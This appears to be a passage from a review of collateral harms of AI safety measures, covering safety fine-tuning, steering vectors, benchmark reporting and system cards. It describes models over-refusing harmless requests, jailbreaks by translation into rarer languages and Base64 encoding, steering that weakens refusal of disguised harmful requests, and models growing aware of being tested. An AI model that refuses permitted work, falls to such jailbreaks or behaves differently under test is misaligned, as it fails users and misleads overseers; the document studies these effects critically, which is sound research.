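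Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this on three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With rank 1, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, while their scores in maths, science and programming stayed close to their original levels. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming, and the smallest model improved on several tests. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals again damaged reasoning, so the refusals alone can't explain the damage.

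The proposed explanation is that a model needs only a small, simple change to learn to refuse, and full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning. However, LoRA was not effective when the researchers used it on an ordinary instruction-following model instead of a reasoning model. They also tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

Another approach is to keep practising reasoning during the safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, mixed maths, programming and general problems with harmful requests. At each step, their algorithm calculates a gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. A gradient shows how changing each weight would change the model's errors, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, a step towards safety would make reasoning worse. The algorithm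 then replaces *g*ₛ with

*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

The correction removes the part of the safety step that conflicts with reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected step does not harm reasoning, though small errors can add up over many steps. The correction also protects only the abilities that the practice problems exercise.

They compared the result with ordinary training on STAR-1, using the average of five tests:

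| Model size | Before | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

STAR-1 lowered scores by between 2.5 and 4.7 points, and the loss was no smaller in the larger models. SAVeR² lowered scores by almost nothing on average, but its models were also trained on maths and programming, which could have made up for a real loss. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same maths and programming training without the safety training. In the largest test, on DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

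Using less safety data may also help. Sun and colleagues began with a short round of fine-tuning on 100 prompts. In the smallest model, this round raised the average safety score from 31% to 72.5% and lowered scores on the other tests by half a point. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised safety only from 44% to 50% and lowered the other scores by 1.6 points. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to get their model to refuse effectively, so training on 1,000 examples five times over may be excessive.

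The safety fine-tuning in *Addition by Subtraction* also caused little loss in general ability. The scores of four small models changed by between −3.7 and +3.0 points on four general tests, and rose by 9 to 14 points on a fifth, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a model takes exams in six subjects, each with 100 questions, before and after safety training:

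| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62 | 64 | +2 |
| Physics | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| History | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| Law | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| Geography | 81 | 83 | +2 |
| Chemistry | 66 | 56 | −10 |
| Average | 66 | 66 | 0 |

A developer who published only average scores could truthfully report no overall loss even if the model gave chemistry students ten more wrong answers in every hundred. Such a loss is plausible in chemistry because safety training may include many examples of refusing questions about poisons and explosives.

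SAVeR² had a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell by only 0.7 points, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Those percentages are consistent with the model solving 66 of 166 problems before the training and 56 after it. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method maintains general ability.

The drop could be partly luck. All seven trained versions of that model in the comparison, including those trained by other methods, scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the original. Either safety training of any kind hurt this model's programming, or the original scored unusually high by chance, which made every trained version look worse.

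An average gain can also hide a loss on a single test. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Llama 3 8B's average score across the five tests rose by 3.1 points, mostly because its TruthfulQA score improved, but its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by 3.7 points.

### Was the safety step to blame?

Researchers should measure a loss of ability, like a rise in over-refusal, against the same model just before its safety training, not against its base model. Even that comparison can't distinguish the effect of safety examples from the effect of any further training. A model may forget some algebra after training on any 1,000 examples, such as recipes. Researchers can check for this by training a second copy on neutral data, with the same number of examples and the same settings. They should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, which determine chance details such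 as the order of the examples.

Here is an invented example, for a model that scored 70% before any further training:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After neutral data | 65% | 67% | 66% | 66% |
| After safety data | 61% | 66% | 65% | 64% |

The model lost six points after safety training. It would have lost four with neutral data, so the safety examples account for about two. That estimate would have been four points using only seed 1 and one point using only seed 2. With differences this small, three seeds may not be enough to show that the safety examples did any extra damage. All six points still matter to someone deciding whether to use the finished model.

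The neutral data should resemble the safety data in form. DirectRefusal contains very short thoughts, so a model trained on it may have learned to think briefly about everything, including maths. A suitable control would pair harmless questions with equally short thoughts and helpful answers. If training on this control did as much damage, brief thinking would be the more likely cause, and developers might be able to avoid the loss while keeping the refusals. Huang and colleagues' main comparison has no such control, so it shows that the safety step did damage but not which part of the data caused it.

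Researchers also often leave out uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Researchers have found that training a model against deceptive behaviour can make it more aware of being tested, so tests may become less reliable for predicting how it behaves in use.

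### Less varied answers

An exam score counts correct answers, so it won't show that a model has started giving everyone the same answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base version of Qwen3-14B and the finished chat version 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the chat model's into 3.6. All ten of the chat model's answers fell into a single group for 57 of the questions, compared with two questions for the base model.

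The method groups answers by the pairs of words they share, so a model that expressed one idea in ten different ways would count as varied. The paper attributes the narrowing to alignment, but its comparison covers everything the developers did after pre-training, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from safety training.

Safety training probably caused little of the narrowing in models' answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tested models after each stage of post-training and found that their answers were already strikingly similar after the first, in which a model learns to follow instructions. The narrowing may largely come from teaching a model to answer questions at all.

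Users can't easily undo the loss of variety caused by training. A setting called temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that raising it does not restore the lost variety. It also cites a study in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. That may not matter to someone who needs one good name for a café, but it could matter to a town if every new café owner asks the same model and gets a similar name.

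Social scientists who use models in place of people in experiments have a related problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. This result, too, is about post-training as a whole rather than safety training alone.

### Confidence and longer reasoning

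A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. According to Askell and colleagues, a model that reports 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 medical questions correctly, but one reports 70% confidence in each answer and the other reports 95%. They are equally accurate, but the second is more likely to persuade someone not to see a doctor.

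There is little direct evidence on whether safety training makes calibration worse. But the loss of variety in answers weakens one common check, in which a user asks the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. The chat version of Qwen3-14B often gave ten similar answers, which would falsely reassure the user if those answers were wrong.

Safety training can also make a model's reasoning longer. Sun and colleagues reward their models for considering whether a request is harmful before answering, even when the request is harmless. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe may therefore wait longer, and perhaps pay more, for the answer. The extra reasoning won't affect scores on a test with no length limit, but it can cause wrong answers under a strict limit like Xie and colleagues'. Researchers have measured accuracy much more thoroughly than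 length, although they could easily report the average number of tokens next to each score.

### Instructions that backfired in Japanese

Research on safety in other languages has mostly found weaker protection than in English. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, cites a study in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating unsafe prompts into less widely used languages. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, makes a stronger claim, that an alignment instruction can make behaviour worse in some languages. ("Iatrogenesis" is harm caused by treatment.)

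The evidence comes from 1,584 simulations. In each one, ten copies of a model played people in a residential facility, where an authority figure presided over increasingly coercive and sexual events. Fukui gave some, all or none of them an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Software then counted private thoughts (*m*), sexual content (*s*) and protective remarks (*p*), mostly by looking for keywords. After putting the three counts on a common scale, Fukui combined them into an index of "collective pathology":

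*C* = *m* + *s* − *p*

As more of the ten received the instruction, the index fell by 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.8 in Japanese, though the Japanese result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.038). Across 16 languages, the index fell as intended in eight and rose or did not clearly change in the other eight.

These results are a good reason not to assume that an instruction tested in English will work in Japanese. They are weak evidence about safety training, because Fukui changed only the instructions, not the models' weights. They are also weak evidence about effects on ordinary users, whose conversations rarely include nine copies of a model or take place in a coercive institution.

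The Japanese result also depends on the model. The English benefit held in all three model families Fukui tested, but the Japanese reversal did not. In a follow-up, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), a related Japanese pattern appeared in only one of four models, Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama data came from the earlier research, so this was not a new replication.

Fukui's second index, for "dissociation", is harder to accept as a measure of harm:

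*D* = *m* + *p* − *s*

*D* rose in 15 of the 16 languages, which Fukui interprets as a gap between what the simulated people said and what they did. But *D* would also rise if the instruction worked perfectly, because more protective remarks and less sexual content both raise it. If protective remarks rose by one unit, sexual content fell by one and private thoughts stayed the same, *C* would fall by two, which counts as an improvement, and *D* would rise by two, which counts as damage.

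The paper also describes the instruction inconsistently, in one place as English in every simulation and in another as translated for each language. If it was always in English, the Japanese-speaking groups were following an instruction in a different language from their conversation, which could have contributed to the reversal.

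## What else changes when a model is steered?

While steering is on, it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. An engineer can switch it off at any moment, whereas any damage from safety fine-tuning stays in the model's weights.

### How steering works

To reduce how much a model flatters its users, an engineer can run it on a few hundred frank texts and a few hundred flattering ones and record the activations at one layer. The engineer subtracts the average for the flattering texts from the average for the frank ones to get the direction *v*, then adds *v* to the model's activations at strength α.

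A real layer has thousands of activations. This invented one has three:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank texts, average | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Flattering texts, average | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Direction *v* (frank minus flattering) | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| A new text, before steering | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| The same text, steered with α = 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The same text, steered with α = 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

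If the model also uses number 3 to represent warmth, steering it to be less flattering will also make it colder. Doubling the steering strength doubles both changes.

More generally, suppose another behaviour depends on a direction *u*. Steering by α*v* moves the activations along *u* by α⟨*v*, *u*⟩, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. A layer with 2,560 numbers, as in the small model Qwen3.5-4B, has at most 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions. If the model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) suggests superposition as the simplest explanation for the off-target changes it measured, but only as a hypothesis, because the theory comes from toy models.

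The example texts can also cause off-target changes. If the flattering texts are longer than the frank ones, *v* will partly be a direction for length, and the steered model may give shorter answers.

Some methods delete a direction instead of adding one. They calculate how far the activations extend along *v* and subtract that amount, so there is no strength to choose. Deletion can still affect other behaviours, because anything that overlaps with *v* loses the overlapping part.

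### Strength as a dose

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) calculated how the benefit and harm of steering should grow with its strength, measured as the size *r* of the added vector. They defined alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which ranges from −1 to 1. They defined helpfulness as the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. By their calculation, when *r* is small, alignment rises linearly with *r*, while helpfulness falls in proportion to *r*².

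A small dose can therefore be a better bargain than a large one. In this invented example, the benefit is *br* and the cost is *cr*², with *b* = 8 and *c* = 2:

| Dose *r* | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The net gain, *br* − *cr*², has slope *b* − 2*cr*, so it peaks at *r* = *b*/(2*c*), which is 2 here. It falls to zero at *r* = *b*/*c*, which is 4 here, and any higher dose does more harm than good. An engineer who looked only at the benefit would pick the highest dose in the table. One who measured the benefit at a dose of 4 and the harm at a dose of 1 could report 32 points gained for two points lost, although no single dose gives that result.

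The subtraction makes sense only if a point of benefit and a point of harm matter equally, and the two scales that Wolf and colleagues used are not comparable in that way. If users mind each lost point twice as much, *c* becomes 4, the best dose falls to 1, and the gain disappears at a dose of 2. Someone has to decide how many wrong answers about medical genetics are acceptable to prevent one racist answer, because the formula doesn't determine that.

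The harm grows with the square of the steering strength because small random disturbances partly cancel out. Suppose a question has two wrong answers, each with weight 1, and steering multiplies one weight by *e*ˣ and the other by *e*⁻ˣ. Their total weight rises from 2 to 2.01 when *x* is 0.1, and to 2.04 when *x* is 0.2, so doubling *x* roughly quadruples the increase.

This depends on steering disturbing unrelated answers at random, which is one of the assumptions in the proof. For the benefit, the proof assumes that the added vectors cleanly separate aligned from misaligned answers in the model's last layer. Alignment is then at least

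tanh(*kr* + arctanh *B*₀),

where *B*₀ is the alignment before steering and *k* is a constant that depends on the model and the direction. This curve is roughly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope at a dose of zero is *k*(1 − *B*₀²), which is 0.75*k* for a model that starts at −0.5 but only about 0.04*k* for one that starts at −0.98. A badly misaligned model may therefore gain very little from the first small dose, while the cost is already rising. At the other end, a model that is almost fully aligned has little left to gain.

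The formula gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, and the model might do worse. Wolf and colleagues infer that small amounts of steering leave performance relatively unharmed. A slowly falling upper limit doesn't prove this, so the claim depends on their experiments.

Those experiments mainly used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The researchers steered the base version away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them, then gave the models questions on subjects such as international law. A dose of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score. Helpfulness fell roughly along a parabola. The researchers describe the loss at that dose only as "still not too great", so readers have to estimate its size from a graph. The parabola seems a reasonable description of these models, but it doesn't give a safe dose for others.

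### Which behaviours shift

Exam questions capture only part of the harm. Siu and colleagues measured nine areas of behaviour, which they call perspectives, using 18 datasets. The areas include refusal, bias, reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery. The researchers applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce:

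- made-up claims that contradict a text the model has been given;
- made-up claims with no support anywhere;
- open agreement with toxic statements about groups;
- stereotyped answers to questions about people;
- refusal of harmful requests.

After each steering intervention, the researchers measured both the target area and the others. They score off-target change as "entanglement", the root mean square of the changes in the other datasets. For example, if results drop by 40 points on one of 16 datasets and stay the same on the rest, entanglement is 10. Improvements raise the score as much as losses do, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour got worse.

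Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76%. Steering against made-up claims shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%, so a researcher who tested the steered models only on science questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

Some of the worst results came from experiments that made the models less safe by removing refusal. This lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%, but that is damage from an attack, not a collateral harm of an alignment intervention. Siu and colleagues did not try to increase refusal. Earlier research had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse everything, and these models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

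The experiments on made-up claims are more relevant here. Steering Llama 3.1 8B against claims that contradict a supplied text made it partly willing to answer harmful requests, much more openly biased and worse at moral judgements. These effects appeared even with conditional steering, which applies the intervention only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for.

Conditional steering generally did about as well as unrestricted steering, or better, on refusal and made-up claims, with less off-target change. It worked badly for bias because the bias prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. The standard experiments used another safeguard, discarding any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, so the main results describe fairly cautious steering. Without that filter, off-target change often more than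 doubled.

An improved score on the target can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared pretrained and fine-tuned models steered against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

### Why steering can pass ordinary tests and fail disguised ones

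Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, use "specificity" for how well an intervention leaves everything except its target alone. They distinguish three kinds, which are easiest to follow with a model that engineers steer to refuse fewer harmless requests:

- *General specificity* means that the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tasks, such as maths.
- *Control specificity* means that closely related behaviour survives, so the model still refuses harmful requests.
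- *Robust specificity* means that this related behaviour also survives unusual conditions, so the model still refuses when someone disguises a harmful request with a jailbreak.

A review of 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks found that eight tested some form of general specificity and two tested control specificity, one of them only partly. None tested robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé then tested five methods on four small models. One method, partial orthogonalisation, is designed to protect proper refusal. It finds one direction for over-refusal and another for refusing harmful requests, then removes from the over-refusal direction whatever overlaps with the other. (Sun and colleagues corrected their training steps in much the same way.) These are its results before and after steering:

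| | Harmless but alarming prompts answered | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Harmful prompts handled safely | The same, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

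Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models, both with this method and with the other four. The drop ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points across the 20 combinations of method and model. Someone who saw only the first three columns of results would miss this and would probably approve the method.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal "harmfulness" score is above zero, and steering lowers every score by 2:

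| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb, asked plainly | 5 | 3 | Still refuses |
| How to build a bomb, with a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Now answers |
| How to make a realistic prop knife for a play | 0.5 | −1.5 | Now answers, as intended |

The plain bomb request is so far above the threshold that steering makes no difference. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, which puts it close to the requests the engineer wants the model to answer. Goyal and Daumé found some support for this explanation in one layer of Qwen, where harmful requests with jailbreaks had activations close to those of harmless requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because they compared the activations in a two-dimensional summary of that one layer.

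They saw a similar pattern when they steered models to trust a supplied text over their own memory. The models became better at using relevant text and could still answer from memory when there was none, but irrelevant text misled them more often. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering a model towards a harmless end can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Training the direction on known jailbreaks might help, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that this would protect against new ones.

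### Testing at one fixed strength

Because the effects depend on the dose, researchers can flatter a method by choosing a different strength for each test. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, prevented this by choosing one operating point per method and model on separate calibration data and keeping it for every later test. Each combination then faced three pass-or-fail gates:

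- *Control:* the model must give the intended answer with an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15 from before steering. There are also minimum standards for accuracy and consistency.
- *Utility:* accuracy on general tests may fall by no more than two percentage points.
- *Robustness:* the model must keep at least 80% of its probability of the intended answer in the hardest of several altered conditions.

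The team published full results for two methods on four models, with refusal as the target. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. The method that uses the average difference in activations passed the utility gate on all four models, while the method that trains a classifier to find the direction failed it on all four.

The effect of steering on general ability depended heavily on the method. On Llama 2 7B, average-difference steering changed scores on four general tests by one percentage point or less. A method that uses the main direction of variation in the activations lowered scores by 20 points in reading comprehension and 14 in general knowledge.

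These failures don't prove the methods are useless at every strength. Ding and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most control, without considering side effects. In the invented dose table, following that rule would mean choosing a dose of 5, where the net gain is negative, over a dose of 2. A weaker setting might have passed the utility gate, although it would have been even less likely to pass the control gate. They also set the thresholds by judgement after looking at development data, so a more lenient team could have passed some of the combinations that failed.

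The robustness results have a more serious problem. The hardest condition was usually Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would give a probability of about 0.5. In the main results for made-up claims and refusal, all 16 probabilities under Base64 were between 0.46 and 0.51. The models may have been unable to read the questions, with or without steering. The score can't rule this out, because it compares a steered model on coded questions with the same steered model on plain ones. An unsteered model answering the coded questions would have been a better comparison.

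This also explains the only pass, which was Gemma 7B with average-difference steering. Gemma's probability started lower than Llama 2 7B's and fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83%. Llama's fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so it kept only 66% and failed, despite finishing higher.

Using a fixed steering strength is still a good idea, because it means the benefit and the harm are measured at the same setting. It works best alongside results at several other strengths, which would show whether slightly weaker steering removes most of the harm.

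### How the choice of benchmark changes the verdict

Even at one strength, an intervention can appear to do almost no harm or quite a lot, depending on the test. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 stories and advice transcripts that reflect Claude's constitution, then used them to train a small add-on for Qwen3.5-4B. They trained a second add-on with similar documents about careful work, which had no ethical content, and subtracted its effect from the first one's. They meant this to remove changes that came only from training on that style of document.

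The add-on has two forms. The steering version adds a direction at every layer and varies its strength with the text. The LoRA version makes a small correction to the weights, so it isn't steering in the strict sense, but engineers can turn it up or down in the same way. Both raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points against attackers who build up to a harmful request over several messages.

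The table gives the costs at the standard strength, as averages of the three training runs that Lowet and Kurzeja report for each version. Partial refusals count as half:

| | Without the add-on | Change with steering version | Change with LoRA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 5.0% | +20.8 points | +19.3 points |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 76.4% | +6.3 | +8.1 |
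| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8% | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96.2% | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 45.8% | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 78.3% | −13.1 | −14.3 |

A developer who tested only knowledge and maths could report little loss, even though the LoRA version solved about 25% of the programming tasks instead of 46%. Lowet and Kurzeja report all of these tests, and describe the side effects on refusals, programming and tool use as moderate. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 10 to 18 points, averaged over the two refusal tests, both with these add-ons and with ordinary steering towards refusal.

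Steering can look harmful on one refusal test but not on the other. Before the subtraction, the constitutional steering add-on raised refusals by about 20 points on XSTest but slightly lowered them on OR-Bench. The model already refused 76% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which left less room for a rise but can't explain a fall, so the two tests must be measuring different kinds of caution.

The random seed used in training also affects the results. The subtracted steering version's refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts was 8 points lower than the original model's with one seed and 19 points higher with another. A team that trained it only once could have reported either result in good faith.

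The add-on trained on careful work serves as a control, like the neutral data in a comparison of safety training. It had no ethical content, yet in its steering form it lowered tool use by 33 points on its own. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training on this kind of document, not from the constitution's values. Subtraction reduced the loss for the steering version from about 29 points to 13. Ordinary steering towards refusal, which involved no such documents, left programming and tool use almost unchanged.

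### Steering during training instead of afterwards

Engineers can also steer a model while they fine-tune it and switch the steering off before deployment. In this "preventative steering", they push the activations *towards* an unwanted trait. Because the steering already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compares this with ordinary steering at run time. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each phrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but they were concerned that the training would also make the model more willing to invent things. They then adjusted each kind of steering until made-up answers were back at their original level:

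| | Strength needed | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93% |
| Steering at run time | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steering during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Run-time steering and steering during training were set to give the same benefit, so their harms can be compared fairly. With run-time steering, the model lost more than half of what it had just learned, and its general knowledge scores fell substantially. Steering during training largely preserved general knowledge.

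The researchers suggest that learning facts and inventing them might be linked because both require the model to become more likely to produce statements that were not in its earlier training. Steering it away from invention at run time could therefore suppress true facts it has only recently learned. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and it used one small model and only 20 questions to measure invention.

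Steering during training lowered the model's accuracy on 1,000 facts from 93% to 79%, or about 140 more wrong answers. The researchers call the side effects "minor", but a company that had fine-tuned a model on its new safety procedures might disagree.

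## Do alignment papers and AI developers report these harms now?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish over-refusal results when they release a new model. These results mostly describe the model with its filters switched off, although filters caused most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues counted in biology. Research papers are harder to judge as a group because few people have counted what they report.

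### Counting the papers

Medical reviewers have checked hundreds of trial articles to count how many reported harms properly. Alignment research has at least one small count of this kind, Goyal and Daumé's review of 12 steering papers, but it covers too few papers and only one type of intervention, so it can't give a percentage for the whole field.

Counting well-known papers would produce a larger but misleading number, because someone who searches for work on over-refusal will find the papers that measured it and miss the defence papers that never mention it.

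For their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded how well each defence worked and, if the paper reported it, how much usefulness the model lost. Their supplementary material includes the record for every study, so somebody could use it to count the defences with no entry for lost usefulness. The count would still need a strict definition of lost usefulness. A paper that tests a new kind of refusal training on one general exam has reported some measure of it, but hasn't shown whether the model still answers harmless questions about fireworks.

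### What developers put in their system cards

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. These are the same model with two levels of filtering. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is open only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

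For the September card, Anthropic tested harmful prompts and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran both sets through the API, the direct connection that programmers use, with no system prompt. It then ran them again with the system prompt that the model gets on the claude.ai website. It gives the same figures for three earlier models:

| | Safe responses to harmful requests (API → claude.ai) | Harmless requests refused (API → claude.ai) |
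|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

This is good reporting. The system prompt includes safety instructions, so it is an alignment intervention, and the same model without it is the right comparison. Anthropic measured the benefit and the harm in the same two settings. All four models responded more safely to harmful requests on the website, but they also refused harmless requests more often there.

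At Fable 5.1's rates, if 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. In practice it would probably cause fewer needless refusals, since most harmless requests don't involve sensitive subjects.

Part of the system prompt's measured benefit may itself be a harm. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, mostly because of its answers to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly and flagged many answers like this for their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. The system prompt makes such answers much less common. Someone who was going to inject anyway might be worse off without the advice, but the table shows its removal only as an improvement.

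The table and its caption don't include the number of prompts Anthropic used. The margin of error for the 0.34% is 0.06 percentage points, which suggests about 36,000 responses if it is a 95% interval and about 9,000 if it is a standard error. The 0% has no reported margin of error.

So many results are near zero that the test can hardly distinguish one new Claude model from the next. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high levels of this problem, called saturation, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. OpenAI had the same problem with its tests of harmful requests and added harder conversations modelled on real use.

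OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI calls the result a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that Astra improved on at least one measure without getting worse on the other. The accompanying text gives no refusal rate or number of prompts, so readers have to estimate the size of the improvement from the chart. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, a harm that a count of refusals would not include.

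Both companies compare their new models with their old ones. This helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show how much harm the safety training does, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-6 Astra may refuse fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and still refuse more than it would have without its safety training.

OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk, and the company applies stricter rules to anyone it believes is under 18. Presumably OpenAI sometimes misjudges a user's age, for example by taking a 30-year-old for a teenager. Its tests for under-18s measure the benefit, which is how well the model follows the stricter rules. A test of the harm would count the harmless questions that the model refuses to answer for teenagers and for adults mistaken for them.

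Developers sometimes admit a harm prominently. In the opening summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model turns down more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 did in cyber-related coding tests, although it is much better at spotting malicious ones. This is much like the first of the 2004 recommendations for medical trials, which was to mention harms in the title or abstract. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to its card, and in September it used the list to announce that it had corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because the original test had been set up wrongly.

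### What the refusal rates leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI ran these refusal tests without the filters that customers get. That makes sense for studying the model itself, but the results can differ greatly from what users experience. In June, the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described "very low rates of over-refusal" in the areas Anthropic tested. Fable 5 launched that month with almost all biology queries blocked. If a filter blocked a student's question about vaccines before it reached the model, the refusal rate wouldn't include it.

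Anthropic publishes some information about its filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, which means up to one in 20 did. The figure doesn't separate wrongly diverted requests from rightly diverted ones. It is also an average over all users, so it could hide a higher rate among groups such as biologists.

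The September card has a more useful test. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations with two older models, used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those the new filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (the rates are in a chart). Anthropic frankly reports this collateral harm, warning that the filters will go on blocking some harmless work, and explains that it chose a "wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

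The clearest figure for lost ability also concerns filters. When Anthropic launched version 5.1, it listed Fable and Mythos side by side in a benchmark table for the first time, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

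This comparison is cleaner than most academic ones because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so apart from chance, only the safeguards can explain the gap. But the two also have identical safety training, so the table doesn't measure any harm from that training. To measure it, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos with a version that had all the same training except the safety training.

A filter can also harm users by sending their requests to a different model. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack worked against the fallback model. A user whose harmless request triggers the filter may therefore get a model that is less capable and easier to attack.

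### Would a refused request count as an incident?

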